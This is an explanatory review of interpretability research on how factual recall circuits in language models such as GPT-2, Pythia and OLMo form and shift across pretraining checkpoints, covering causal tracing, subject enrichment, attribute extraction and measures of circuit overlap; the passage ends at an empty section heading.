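# How factual recall circuits form and relocate during language model pretraining

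## How a trained language model recalls a fact, and how its checkpoints are compared

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Developers pretrain it by running it over a very large corpus and, after each batch of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that its predictions improve slightly. Nobody enters facts into the model, but after pretraining it will continue "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", which researchers call factual recall. A fact here is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). An attribute is any property of a subject that could be the answer in such a triple, so Ottawa, French and the dollar are all attributes of Canada.

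Since 2022, researchers have worked out much of how fully trained models get from "Canada" to "Ottawa" when recalling a capital. The parts of the model that account for such a prediction, together with the connections between them, form a circuit. Researchers began studying how factual recall circuits form during pretraining more recently. They can do this because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. By comparing checkpoints, they can examine when each part of a circuit appears, whether the parts used to recall a fact early in training are still used later, and whether recall spreads over more of the network.

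### One prompt through the network

The prompt enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them, and "The capital of Canada is" makes five. The network turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the five vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters). No layer overwrites the vectors that reach it. Each one computes two updates and adds them:

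$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of its feed-forward block. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At "is", a head assigns a weight to each position up to and including that one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by the head's own matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream. The vector at "Canada" can therefore include information from "The capital of" but not from "is". The feed-forward block, which most papers call the MLP, transforms each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a longer list of hidden units, a nonlinear function damps some of them, and a second matrix maps the list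 back to the original size. Each hidden unit is a neuron, and an active neuron adds its own fixed direction to the stream. A few studies also count the value-output directions of an attention head as neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

Every part of the network adds to the same stream, so we can estimate how much a given head or neuron added to the score of "Ottawa". Attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones, so in a prompt such as "Canada has its capital in", the network processes "Canada" before any word of the relation. The information it loads at that position therefore can't depend on which attribute the rest of the prompt specifies.

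### Causal tracing and the early site

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which vectors in this grid of positions and layers a factual answer depends on. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs. In the clean run the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the experimenter records every internal vector. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, at three times the standard deviation of embeddings, which usually destroys the answer. The last run repeats the corrupted one but puts back a single clean vector at one position and one layer. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the indirect effect of that vector:

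$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Large effects clustered at two sites, a late one at the final token in the last layers and an early one at the last subject token in the middle layers. The late site was expected, since the network produces its answer there, but the early site was a new finding. When Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward contribution at the early site, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. As a control, they also restored a clean vector at the subject but froze the feed-forward blocks above it in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors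 in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so the restored information had to pass through the middle feed-forward blocks to produce the answer. Freezing attention in the same way caused no such loss.

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from this that the middle feed-forward blocks take in an encoding of the subject and output its properties, which attention then copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle blocks could hold a given fact equally well. If so, the choice of middle layer for storing (Canada, capital, Ottawa) should make little difference to the training loss, and there is no obvious reason for the fact to stay in the same layer from one checkpoint to the next. Whether a large indirect effect marks where the weights store a fact is a separate and disputed question.

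Causal tracing is one case of activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) explains how patching can also work in the opposite direction, by corrupting a state instead of restoring it. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the experimenter overwrites a component's state with the average state that other country names produce in the same template, then measures how far the score of "Paris" falls. Restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. A component with a backup can be sufficient without being necessary. Ablation is a cruder method that sets a component's output to zero or to its average and measures the damage. All of these methods require a separate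 run for every component or group, which takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. Studies of individual neurons therefore often use attribution scores, which estimate a component's contribution without removing it.

### Enrichment, relation, extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves through the model during recall. They took about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Then they blocked attention from the final position to chosen earlier tokens, in a window of nine neighbouring layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other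 tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45% in lower layers. So information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

To find out what the subject's last token carries by then, they converted its vector into scores over the vocabulary, as if it were a final prediction, and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in a list of words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 for the averaged embeddings of the subject's tokens. Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks at that position lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention there lowered it by less than 30%. Adding attributes to the subject's vector in this way is called subject enrichment, and early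 feed-forward blocks do most of it.

Attribute extraction is the step in which the final position takes the requested attribute from the enriched subject. The eventual answer was the highest-scoring token in at least one layer's attention update for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, and in at least one feed-forward update for 31.3%. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads select it from among many tokens rather than copying the top-ranked one. In 30.2% of these extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues could read the pairing of subject and answer from a head's weight matrix. The pairings in GPT-2 were spread over about 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Extraction heads therefore hold some factual knowledge, which a search limited to feed-forward blocks will miss.

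Geva and colleagues tested how extraction depends on enrichment by taking the subject's vectors from an early point (the embeddings, or layer 1, 5, 10 or 20) and feeding them to all later attention layers in place of the enriched ones. Extraction fell by up to 50% in GPT-2. The same substitution at other positions did less harm, so enrichment matters most at the subject. The test concerns the order of layers in a finished model and doesn't establish that enrichment must come first in training. An extraction head would have little to extract without enrichment, but weak forms of both could develop together.

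### Partial contributions that add up

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) looked more closely at the heads and found that the last step is more complicated than it had seemed. It split each head's contribution to the answer's score by the token it came from, mainly in Pythia-2.8B and on a small set of handwritten prompts. It classed a head as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution came from the subject tokens as from the relation tokens, as a relation head if the reverse was true, and as a mixed head if the ratio fell in between.

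Subject heads promote attributes of the subject regardless of what the prompt asks. On a prompt that asks for Michael Jordan's country, one such head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote a whole class of answers, such as capital cities, almost regardless of the subject. Feed-forward blocks at the final position do much the same. On "The capital of Canada is", subject heads would raise "Ottawa" along with other Canadian words, and relation heads would raise it along with "London", "Rome" and "Canberra", so only "Ottawa" would get a boost from both. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a test for divisibility by six that adds 1 if a number is even, adds 1 if it is a multiple of three, and subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only when both conditions hold.

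If recall works by addition, a model may learn a fact in parts. Given a prompt that begins "The capital of", a checkpoint might predict capitals in general long before it favours the right one. Addition also changes what an ablation can show, because removing one contributor narrows the right answer's margin but may not change the model's answer.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied a single task in depth. They took 1,500 athletes whose sport Pythia 2.8B could name (baseball, basketball or American football) and traced the computation from name to sport. The first two layers combine the name's tokens at its last token. The feed-forward blocks of layers 2 to 6 turn the result into a representation from which a linear readout can recover the sport, and a few attention heads, mainly head 20 of layer 16, extract it. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 upwards with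 a readout built from that one head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The sport could also be recovered with little loss when the model was given the name alone, as expected if enrichment runs before the relation is known.

The upper boundary of the layer 2 to 6 range is somewhat arbitrary. According to the team, almost any endpoint between layers 4 and 15 would have worked, because the simplified circuit's match to the model improved fairly smoothly as they added layers. If the boundary fell at layer 8 in another checkpoint, the underlying change might be slight.

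Lv and colleagues disagree with Geva and colleagues about where the model converts the subject into the answer. Using 225 prompts built from 15 countries and 15 templates, they found two heads in GPT-2 small that carry the country's name to the final position, where a later feed-forward block turns "France" into "Paris". They report the same pattern in models up to Llama 2 7B. One of the two heads also maps countries to capitals on its own, so even in this account part of the conversion happens inside attention. Both accounts can be true of one model, since Geva and colleagues saw feed-forward extraction in almost a third of prompts. An experimenter who compares checkpoints by watching only the subject's last token would miss any conversion that happens at the end of the prompt.

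### How well the account has held up

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on four newer models. Two of them, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, write text from left to right. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens anywhere in a text. All four showed an early feed-forward site at the last subject token and a late attention site at the answer position. The peaks were lower and broader in the diffusion models, even for facts on which both kinds of model were equally confident. LLaDA is stronger evidence than Dream that diffusion training itself produces these sites, because LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited them.

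Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared a wider set of 17 models, with 100 facts at a time, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found a difference between model families. Restoring clean states produced the familiar peak in early feed-forward layers in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in the DeepSeek models built from Qwen, restoring early attention at the last subject token also had large effects. Park and Jo see a secondary early-attention effect in Qwen and Dream too.

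Choe and colleagues then cut out the layers where the effect was most concentrated. Cutting feed-forward layers removed 70 to 89% of the effect in all four of their main models. Cutting attention layers removed 31% in GPT-2 XL, 8% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and none in the small DeepSeek model. For Qwen, this test therefore implicated the feed-forward layers, whereas the previous one had implicated attention. They attribute this to information bypassing a single blocked attention layer. When they instead zeroed five consecutive layers at a time, early attention did matter in Qwen models.

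In Pythia, early attention joins the pieces of athletes' names. That alone does not explain the Qwen pattern, which persisted when Choe and colleagues used single-token subjects. They also could not explain it by the size of the feed-forward blocks, the number or type of heads, or the vocabulary. The difference between model families has exceptions too, since blocking early attention did the clearer damage in Llama 3.2 3B.

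Across model families, the early layers matter at the subject's last token, and attention is important at the end. The kind of component that matters in those early layers varies with the model and, to some extent, with the test. The 17 models include neither Pythia nor any OLMo model, two families whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers studying training in either family have to identify which kind of component matters in the final checkpoint before they can describe how its role changed.

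### The public checkpoint series

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia*, a suite of language models for studying training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on the Pile, a public English corpus, and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Every training run covered about 300 billion tokens, and for each version of the corpus, all sizes trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) up to step 143,000. Biderman and colleagues also released a tool that reconstructs the text used at each step, so a researcher can check whether a fact had appeared in training by a given checkpoint.

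The Allen Institute for AI publishes the OLMo family. The family's first generation, OLMo, includes a 7-billion-parameter model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many feed-forward experts instead of one feed-forward block. It routes each token to a few of these experts, whereas a dense model uses all its weights for every token. A fact can therefore be stored in more places within a layer.

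OLMo 2 comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which uses 32 checkpoints of the 1-billion model, reports that the model's main run lasted 1,907,359 steps and four trillion tokens. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the 7-billion model has 32 layers and that its earliest public checkpoint comes after a billion tokens. The 7-billion model also trained on about four trillion tokens in its main run, but in 928,646 steps. Each of its steps therefore covers about twice as much text as a step of the smaller model, so comparisons between the two should use tokens rather than steps.

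*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a separate series of 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. According to the checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), OLMo 3 7B has a first stage of 1,413,814 steps, a second of 47,600 and a third of 11,921.

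A new training stage can change a model far more than the stage's length suggests. *How2Everything* (2026) scored OLMo 2 checkpoints on writing how-to instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.8 to 10.4 over the last 186,000 steps of its main run, then to 22.3 after the short stage that followed. If a circuit looks different before and after a change of stage, slow drift is only one possible cause.

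Few studies use every checkpoint. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several model families at about 20 checkpoints each within the first trillion tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses no OLMo 2 7B checkpoints between steps 256,000 and 512,000, a gap of about 1.1 trillion tokens. Components could enter and leave a circuit within such a gap without appearing in it at either checkpoint. Doubling the step count each time suits a process that is fast at first and slow later, but late comparisons then span much more training than early ones, which should affect how much neighbouring checkpoints differ.

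### What it means for a fact to move

A fact's location in a model can be described at several levels of detail. In Pythia-2.8B, a researcher can look for a fact among 32 layers, among 1,024 attention heads (32 per layer) and 32 feed-forward blocks, or among roughly 330,000 feed-forward neurons. At each level, the researcher can also examine each token of the prompt separately.

| Grain | What would count as a move | Usual measurement |
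|---|---|---|
| Token position | The decisive effect passes from the last subject token to the final token | Causal tracing, blocked attention |
| Layer | The early site peaks at layer 8 where it had peaked at layer 15 | Causal tracing, often over a window of layers |
| Head or block | One extraction head loses its role and another takes it on | Patching or ablation of single components |
| Neuron | Different hidden units in the same block carry the attribute | Attribution scores |

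The neurons used to recall a fact can all change while the layer stays the same, so stability at a coarse level does not establish stability at finer levels. Geva and colleagues zero ten layers at once in their sublayer tests, and Park and Jo restore a window of layers because restoring single layers has too little effect, so neither method could detect a shift of one or two layers. "Head 20 of layer 16" refers to the same slot throughout one training run, but head numbering is arbitrary across separately trained models. Even within one run, the head in that slot can change what it does while the slot remains part of the circuit.

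The claim that recall becomes "more distributed" is equally loose, and it has at least three readings: more components take part, the contributions become less concentrated, or the removal of a fixed share of components does less damage. They can disagree. Suppose that ten components could contribute to a fact. At an early checkpoint four of them supply 25% each; later one supplies 82% and the other nine 2% each. The number of participants has risen from four to ten, so on a count recall has spread. Choe and colleagues measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

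$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L \sum_i x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the contribution of component $i$ and $L$ the number of components. It is 0 when all contribute equally and approaches 1 when a single one does everything. In the example it rises from 0.60 to 0.72, so by this measure recall has become more concentrated.

Removing a component can give a different result from both, because other components may compensate for its absence. In the Qwen result above, the effect of attention was concentrated in one layer, yet removing that layer reduced the effect by only 8%. The result also depends on whether the experimenter removes the top 1% of components or a random 1%.

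To decide whether the same components carry a fact at two checkpoints, many studies list the important components at each and compute the set overlap, or Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap runs from 0, for no shared members, to 1, for identical sets. Small random sets overlap very little. If each of two sets contains a random 1% of all neurons, they share 0.01% of the total on average and their union covers 1.99%, which gives an overlap of about 0.5%. A measured overlap of 20% is then forty times the chance level, although two sets of equal size with that overlap share only a third of their members. Repeating the measurement on one checkpoint with equivalent prompts will also give less than full overlap, so a difference between checkpoints counts as change only if it is larger than the difference between these repeated measurements.

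Growth can also make the overlap misleading. Suppose a set has 94 members at one checkpoint and 233 at a later one, including all of the original 94. The overlap is 94/233, or 0.40. Two sets of equal size would have the same overlap if new members had replaced about 43% of the old ones. An overlap of 0.40 alone therefore doesn't show whether a circuit replaced nearly half its parts or kept them all and added more. The share of the earlier set that survives distinguishes the two cases, because it is 100% in the growing circuit and 57% in the other.

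## The order in which the steps of recall appear in public training runs

In a finished model, enrichment runs before extraction, but the two steps may develop in a different order during training. To find out, a researcher would have to measure both steps at many checkpoints of the same run.

There is little direct evidence about the order in which the steps of recall appear. Most of it is one set of curves for one model, Pythia-1.4B, and these compare the lower half of the network with the upper half rather than individual heads or neurons. The indirect evidence comes from a single factual prompt, whole relations, and attention heads that copy text without recalling facts.

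### Two ways to get a fact wrong

In *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers. If recall has two steps, it can fail at either one. When a model names Paris as the twin city of Toulouse, it has loaded relevant information about Toulouse but selected the wrong part. If it answers "January" where the prompt calls for the home country of Orica, an Australian company, it seems to have loaded almost nothing about the company.

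To sort errors into these two kinds, Yu and colleagues turned causal tracing around. They measured how far a model prefers the wrong answer $o'$ to the right one $o$ by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. One run records the internal states while the model makes its mistake. A second run adds noise to the first token of the subject, and the experimenters keep only noise that moves the model towards the truth. The third run repeats the noisy one but puts back a single state from the first. If the preference for the wrong answer returns, that state helped to cause the error. They then compared the average effect in the upper half of the layers, at the last relation token, with the average effect in the lower half, at the first subject token:

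$$\Delta \mathrm{IE} = \mathrm{IE}_{\text{late}} - \mathrm{IE}_{\text{early}}$$

A negative value marks a failure of enrichment, and any other value marks a failure of extraction. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 31.9% of 6,097 errors were enrichment failures and 68.1% were extraction failures. The two groups also responded differently to noise, which the sorting rule did not guarantee. Helpful noise made the right answer overtake the wrong one in about half of the trials on extraction failures, but in only 22% of those on enrichment failures. One weakness is that the early score uses the first subject token, while Geva and colleagues found enrichment at the last. The score may therefore miss part of enrichment when a subject has several tokens.

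A later version of the paper uses a simpler rule. It converts the feed-forward outputs at the subject into scores over the vocabulary and takes the right answer's best rank in any of them. If that rank is within the top 1% (about 500 tokens for Pythia), the rule treats enrichment as successful and the error as a failure of extraction. By this rule, 30.2% of the finished Pythia-6.9B's errors were failures of enrichment and 69.8% were failures of extraction, close to the split in Llama 2. The 1% cutoff is a convention. Correct answers have a low average rank in GPT-2's subject vectors, which is not quite the same measurement but suggests that a model can use a fact even when the answer does not rank very high.

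Only the first version of the paper follows both steps through training. Yu and colleagues ran 8,345 prompts through 32 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. At each checkpoint, they multiplied the output of each attention or feed-forward module by the output matrix's row for the correct answer, which estimates how much the module adds to that answer's score. They averaged these estimates separately over the feed-forward modules in the lower 12 layers and the attention modules in the upper 12. They also grouped the prompts by their result at the last checkpoint, as correct answers, enrichment failures or extraction failures.

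The lower feed-forward contribution rose over roughly the first half of training, in nearly the same way for correct answers and extraction failures, but became negative for enrichment failures. The upper attention contribution started to rise only after the lower blocks had levelled off, and it reached high values only for facts that the finished model answers correctly. Yu and colleagues place the start of this later rise at about the "70-th pretraining step", which appears to mean checkpoint 70, since they number their checkpoints from 0 to 153. Checkpoint 70 is step 60,000, or about 126 billion tokens and 42% of the way through training, which fits the rest of their description. The literal 70th step would come after 150 million tokens, which is too early if the lower blocks needed half of the run.

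The curves support the view that enrichment comes first, but with several reservations. They show what each half of the network adds to the answer's score, and the causal test was run only on the last checkpoint. Grouping prompts by their final outcome also partly determines the result, though not the timing, because facts that the finished model gets right are likely to end with a high contribution from attention whatever happened earlier. A more serious problem is that each curve averages over thousands of facts. If the model learns both steps early for common facts and late for rarer ones, the averages are weak evidence of the order in which it learns them for any single fact.

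The choice of checkpoints also leaves a gap in the curves between about 1 and 10 billion tokens, when attention changes considerably. Pythia's early checkpoints come at steps that double, so taking every fifth one gives steps 0, 16 and 512, and then step 5,000.

### Why attention might come second

One reason to expect this order is that feed-forward layers receive a clearer training signal for simple associations. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) followed Pythia-1B on the prompt "Madrid is located in". The model gave "the" a high probability from about step 10. The probability of "Spain" rose only later, and at step 14,000 it was still just 0.16 times that of "the".

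"The" is a top prediction early in training because of the word "in", not because of anything about Madrid. Chen and colleagues gave three Pythia models 30 bare prepositions, and then 40 sentences ending in a preposition, and "the" became a top prediction at around step 10 in both cases. They also traced part of this effect to one matrix in the last feed-forward block of Pythia-1B. When they replaced that matrix with a low-rank approximation that kept 1.25% of its rank, the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. They searched for the layer and the amount of rank reduction that worked best, so the size of the effect is partly a result of that search.

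The explanation uses an artificial task. The vocabulary has $N$ ordinary tokens and one generic token, which, like "the", is the same in every sequence. One of the ordinary tokens is a trigger, which represents "in". Each sequence has its own randomly chosen answer, and each trigger is followed by that answer with probability $1-\alpha$ or by the generic token with probability $\alpha$. The sequence ends on a trigger, and the model has to predict the next token. It can infer the answer only from what followed earlier triggers in the sequence.

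Chen and colleagues then worked out the first training update for a model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, with all the trainable weights at zero. At that point the model gives every token the same probability, $1/(N+1)$. The update raises the score of the token that actually came next, in proportion to the gap between what happened and what the model predicted. The feed-forward layer receives the vector of the last token, which is always the trigger, so its updates towards the generic token all reinforce each other. On average they come to

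$$\alpha - \frac{1}{N+1} \approx \alpha$$

The attention layer at first spreads its weight evenly over the whole sequence. It therefore receives an average in which each token has a share of about $1/N$, and it contributes only about $\alpha/N$ to the generic prediction. With the 65 ordinary tokens in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the signal would be about 65 times weaker, and it is also noisier. To learn the association, attention needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $N$, while the number the feed-forward layer needs hardly grows with the vocabulary. The weights that determine which tokens the layer attends to get no update in the first step, because they have no effect on the output until the layer has learned to pass information on.

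Once the feed-forward layer has learned to predict the generic token, only the answer remains to be learned, and the attention weights begin to favour positions where an ordinary token follows a trigger. A two-layer model trained on the same task behaved much as the theory predicts. After about five steps it predicted the generic token almost every time, and only then did it learn to find the answer. When Chen and colleagues removed its second feed-forward block after training, the model gave the right answer with a probability of about 0.98.

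The argument is weak where it explains how attention learns to avoid the generic token. One version of the derivation requires that token to be rarer in the sequence than the others, and Chen and colleagues note that the result would reverse if it were more common. English text may not meet this condition, because its most common word is "the", a generic token.

The feed-forward layer in this argument acts at the end of the prompt and learns what tends to follow "in". This involves no fact about Madrid, so it isn't enrichment. Chen and colleagues class factual recall with the tasks that need attention, because the answer depends on both the subject and the relation. A similar calculation might apply at the subject, where a feed-forward block that repeatedly receives "Madrid" could learn whatever consistently appears nearby, but they do not derive that case.

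The prompt is also a poor measure of when the model learns the fact. Pythia-1B continues it with "the north of Spain", which names the right country, and answers "Spain" directly if the prompt ends in "the country of". A low probability for "Spain" straight after "in" can therefore mean that the model gives more probability to another phrasing that names Spain. Chen and colleagues tried 20 more factual prompts, but they used them to compare full and simplified models, not to follow training. The Madrid curve shows only that a generic habit came before a specific answer for one prompt in one training run.

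Some kinds of attention head form early, which would be unexpected if a weak signal were the only thing holding attention back. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked individual heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, at up to ten checkpoints per model. It looked for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head responds to a new A by attending to that B. The test sequences were random tokens with one such repetition, and a head counted as an induction head if it gave the correct position more than 50 times as much attention as a typical other position.

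In Pythia 1B, the strongest head scored 3.9 on this measure at 1.1 billion tokens and 171.8 at 6.3 billion. At least five heads had passed by then. OLMo 1B had three heads that passed by 23 billion tokens. OLMoE already had at least five at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so they may have formed well before that.

Pythia's shared training order allows a rough comparison with Pythia-1.4B. Copying heads were in place after about one-twentieth as many tokens as it took for upper attention to begin favouring correct facts. So extraction can't arrive late because attention is generally unable to move information between positions. A more likely reason is that an extraction head needs a subject vector that other layers have filled, whereas an induction head copies a token already in the prompt. Models trained from scratch on invented biographies also go through a plateau before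 they begin to recall individual facts. However, Xu did not measure factual recall, and each of his models comes from a single training run.

Xu also compared the heads that passed when induction first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. The set overlap was only 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, heads joined and none left, while in the other two models strong early heads dropped out. Ablating three such heads in Pythia reduced accuracy on the copying task by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed and had no measurable effect at the end of training. But one head in OLMoE whose score had fallen from 156 to 1 still mattered when Xu removed it. It had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current token, which is an earlier step of the same copying process. A head can thus drop off a list of important components because the test covers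 only one of the circuit's jobs.

The three Pythia heads that lost their function became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Sinks made up 10.9% of Pythia 1B's heads at 6 billion tokens, 46.1% at 80 billion and 57.8% at the end of training. Many heads were therefore still changing while extraction seems to develop, and the heads that perform extraction in a finished model may have been doing something else at a much earlier checkpoint.

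### Common facts arrive first

A single turning point for all facts would be surprising anyway, because a model meets some facts thousands of times more often than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied this with linear relation decoders. Such a decoder replaces most of the recall process with one matrix and one constant vector:

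$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the subject's vector at a middle layer, and $o$ is the last layer's output vector at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. The matrix $W$ describes how $o$ changes when $s$ changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor chosen for each relation. If one decoder works for nearly every country and its capital, the model computes the relation in much the same way for all of them.

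Merullo and colleagues scored decoders on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the decoder gives the same answer as the model. Causality is a harder test, in which the experimenter uses the decoder to edit a subject's vector and checks whether the model's answer changes as intended, for instance from the trumpet to the guitar for Miles Davis. They relied mainly on causality because faithfulness can be misleading at early checkpoints, where a decoder can easily match a model that answers "the" for every subject.

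"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" fitted linear decoders for 25 factual relations at eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. It also counted how often each subject and its answer had appeared in the same training sequence by each checkpoint. These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, which measures how often editing the subject's representation through the decoder changes the model's answer to the intended one. The correlation was weaker for counts of subjects alone (0.66) or answers alone (0.59). In OLMo-7B, average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, while OLMo-1B needed about 4,000. These thresholds held regardless of the stage of training. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens were very likely to have a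 good decoder already, although some relations below it had one too.

This makes the turn at 126 billion tokens in Pythia-1.4B harder to interpret. In OLMo-7B, the route from subject to answer worked for some common relations after a third as many tokens. The models differ in size and training data, so their token counts aren't strictly comparable, but an average over many relations could show a late turn because most of them reach the necessary frequency late. Accuracy curves for OLMo-7B also differ between relations. Tracking facts of similar frequency together would be a better way to establish the order of the two steps.

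Decoders alone can't separate the steps. A decoder can be faithful only if the subject vector already carries the attribute. In the causality test, the experimenter writes the attribute into the vector, so a high score mainly shows that the later layers can use it there, which is closer to a test of extraction. The earliest checkpoint comes after 41 billion tokens, by which point both steps were already in place for the most common relations. A decoder also covers everything from one middle layer to the end of the network, so it doesn't identify the heads or blocks involved.

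### Reading early checkpoints through a changing output matrix

Most of these measurements pass through the output matrix (also called the unembedding), which turns the network's last vector into scores for the vocabulary. Training changes this matrix along with everything else. The score of a token is the product of the hidden vector $h$ and the token's row $w$ in the matrix, so between two checkpoints it changes by

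$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

The first term reflects a change in what the network has computed, and the second reflects a change in how the matrix decodes it. Either change could raise the probability of "Spain".

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked every row of the matrix over 32 checkpoints in three Pythia models and found that the matrix reorganizes most between steps 512 and 1,600 (about 1 to 3.4 billion tokens). OLMo 2 7B showed a similar peak between steps 9,000 and 28,000 (roughly 40 to 120 billion tokens), but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

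They then compared what the last vector contains with what the model outputs, using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from the model's vectors. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, yet the model chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. With a faster matrix, the gap between probe and output closed sooner, while the final loss hardly changed. So when an ability appears in a model's answers depends partly on how fast the output matrix learns, even though that matrix has little to do with the ability itself.

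Reading every checkpoint through the final matrix does not reliably solve the problem. At step 1,000 of Pythia-1B, it raised accuracy on the agreement task from 0.800 to 0.925. But accuracy fell to 0.566 when He and colleagues rotated the final matrix to line up with the early one before using it, so the gain depended on how the two sets of coordinates happened to be oriented.

None of their tasks involved facts, but the early part of the Madrid curve falls in the affected period, so at step 500 Pythia-1B might have encoded more about Spain than its answers showed. The lag is much less of a concern for the turn in Pythia-1.4B, because it is largest in the first few thousand steps and can't explain a change at step 60,000. The curves also have no points between steps 512 and 5,000, when the whole reorganization takes place, and He and colleagues found that later states are read best by their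 own matrix or a neighbouring one.

Those curves have a related problem. Yu and colleagues applied the output matrix to the lower layers, whose outputs still pass through the rest of the network, and they acknowledge that the projection is only approximate there. If a lower block writes "Spanish city" in a form that only later layers can convert into "Spain", the projection won't detect that information. The measured contribution could then rise because the block's outputs align more closely with the matrix's directions or grow longer, even if they carry no more information. Ranks aren't affected by vector length because they ignore overall scale, but they depend on the same matrix.

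This probably makes enrichment look later than it is. Correcting for it would leave enrichment first and widen the gap before extraction, so the order of the steps is more certain than the date of enrichment. He and colleagues recommend reporting probe results alongside the model's outputs, with the same probe on the untrained network as a baseline. For recall, a researcher could train a probe at each checkpoint to read a city's country from the vector at the city's last token. Blocking attention to that token at the same checkpoints would show when the answer starts to depend on it.

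## Circuits for 160 facts traced through 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B

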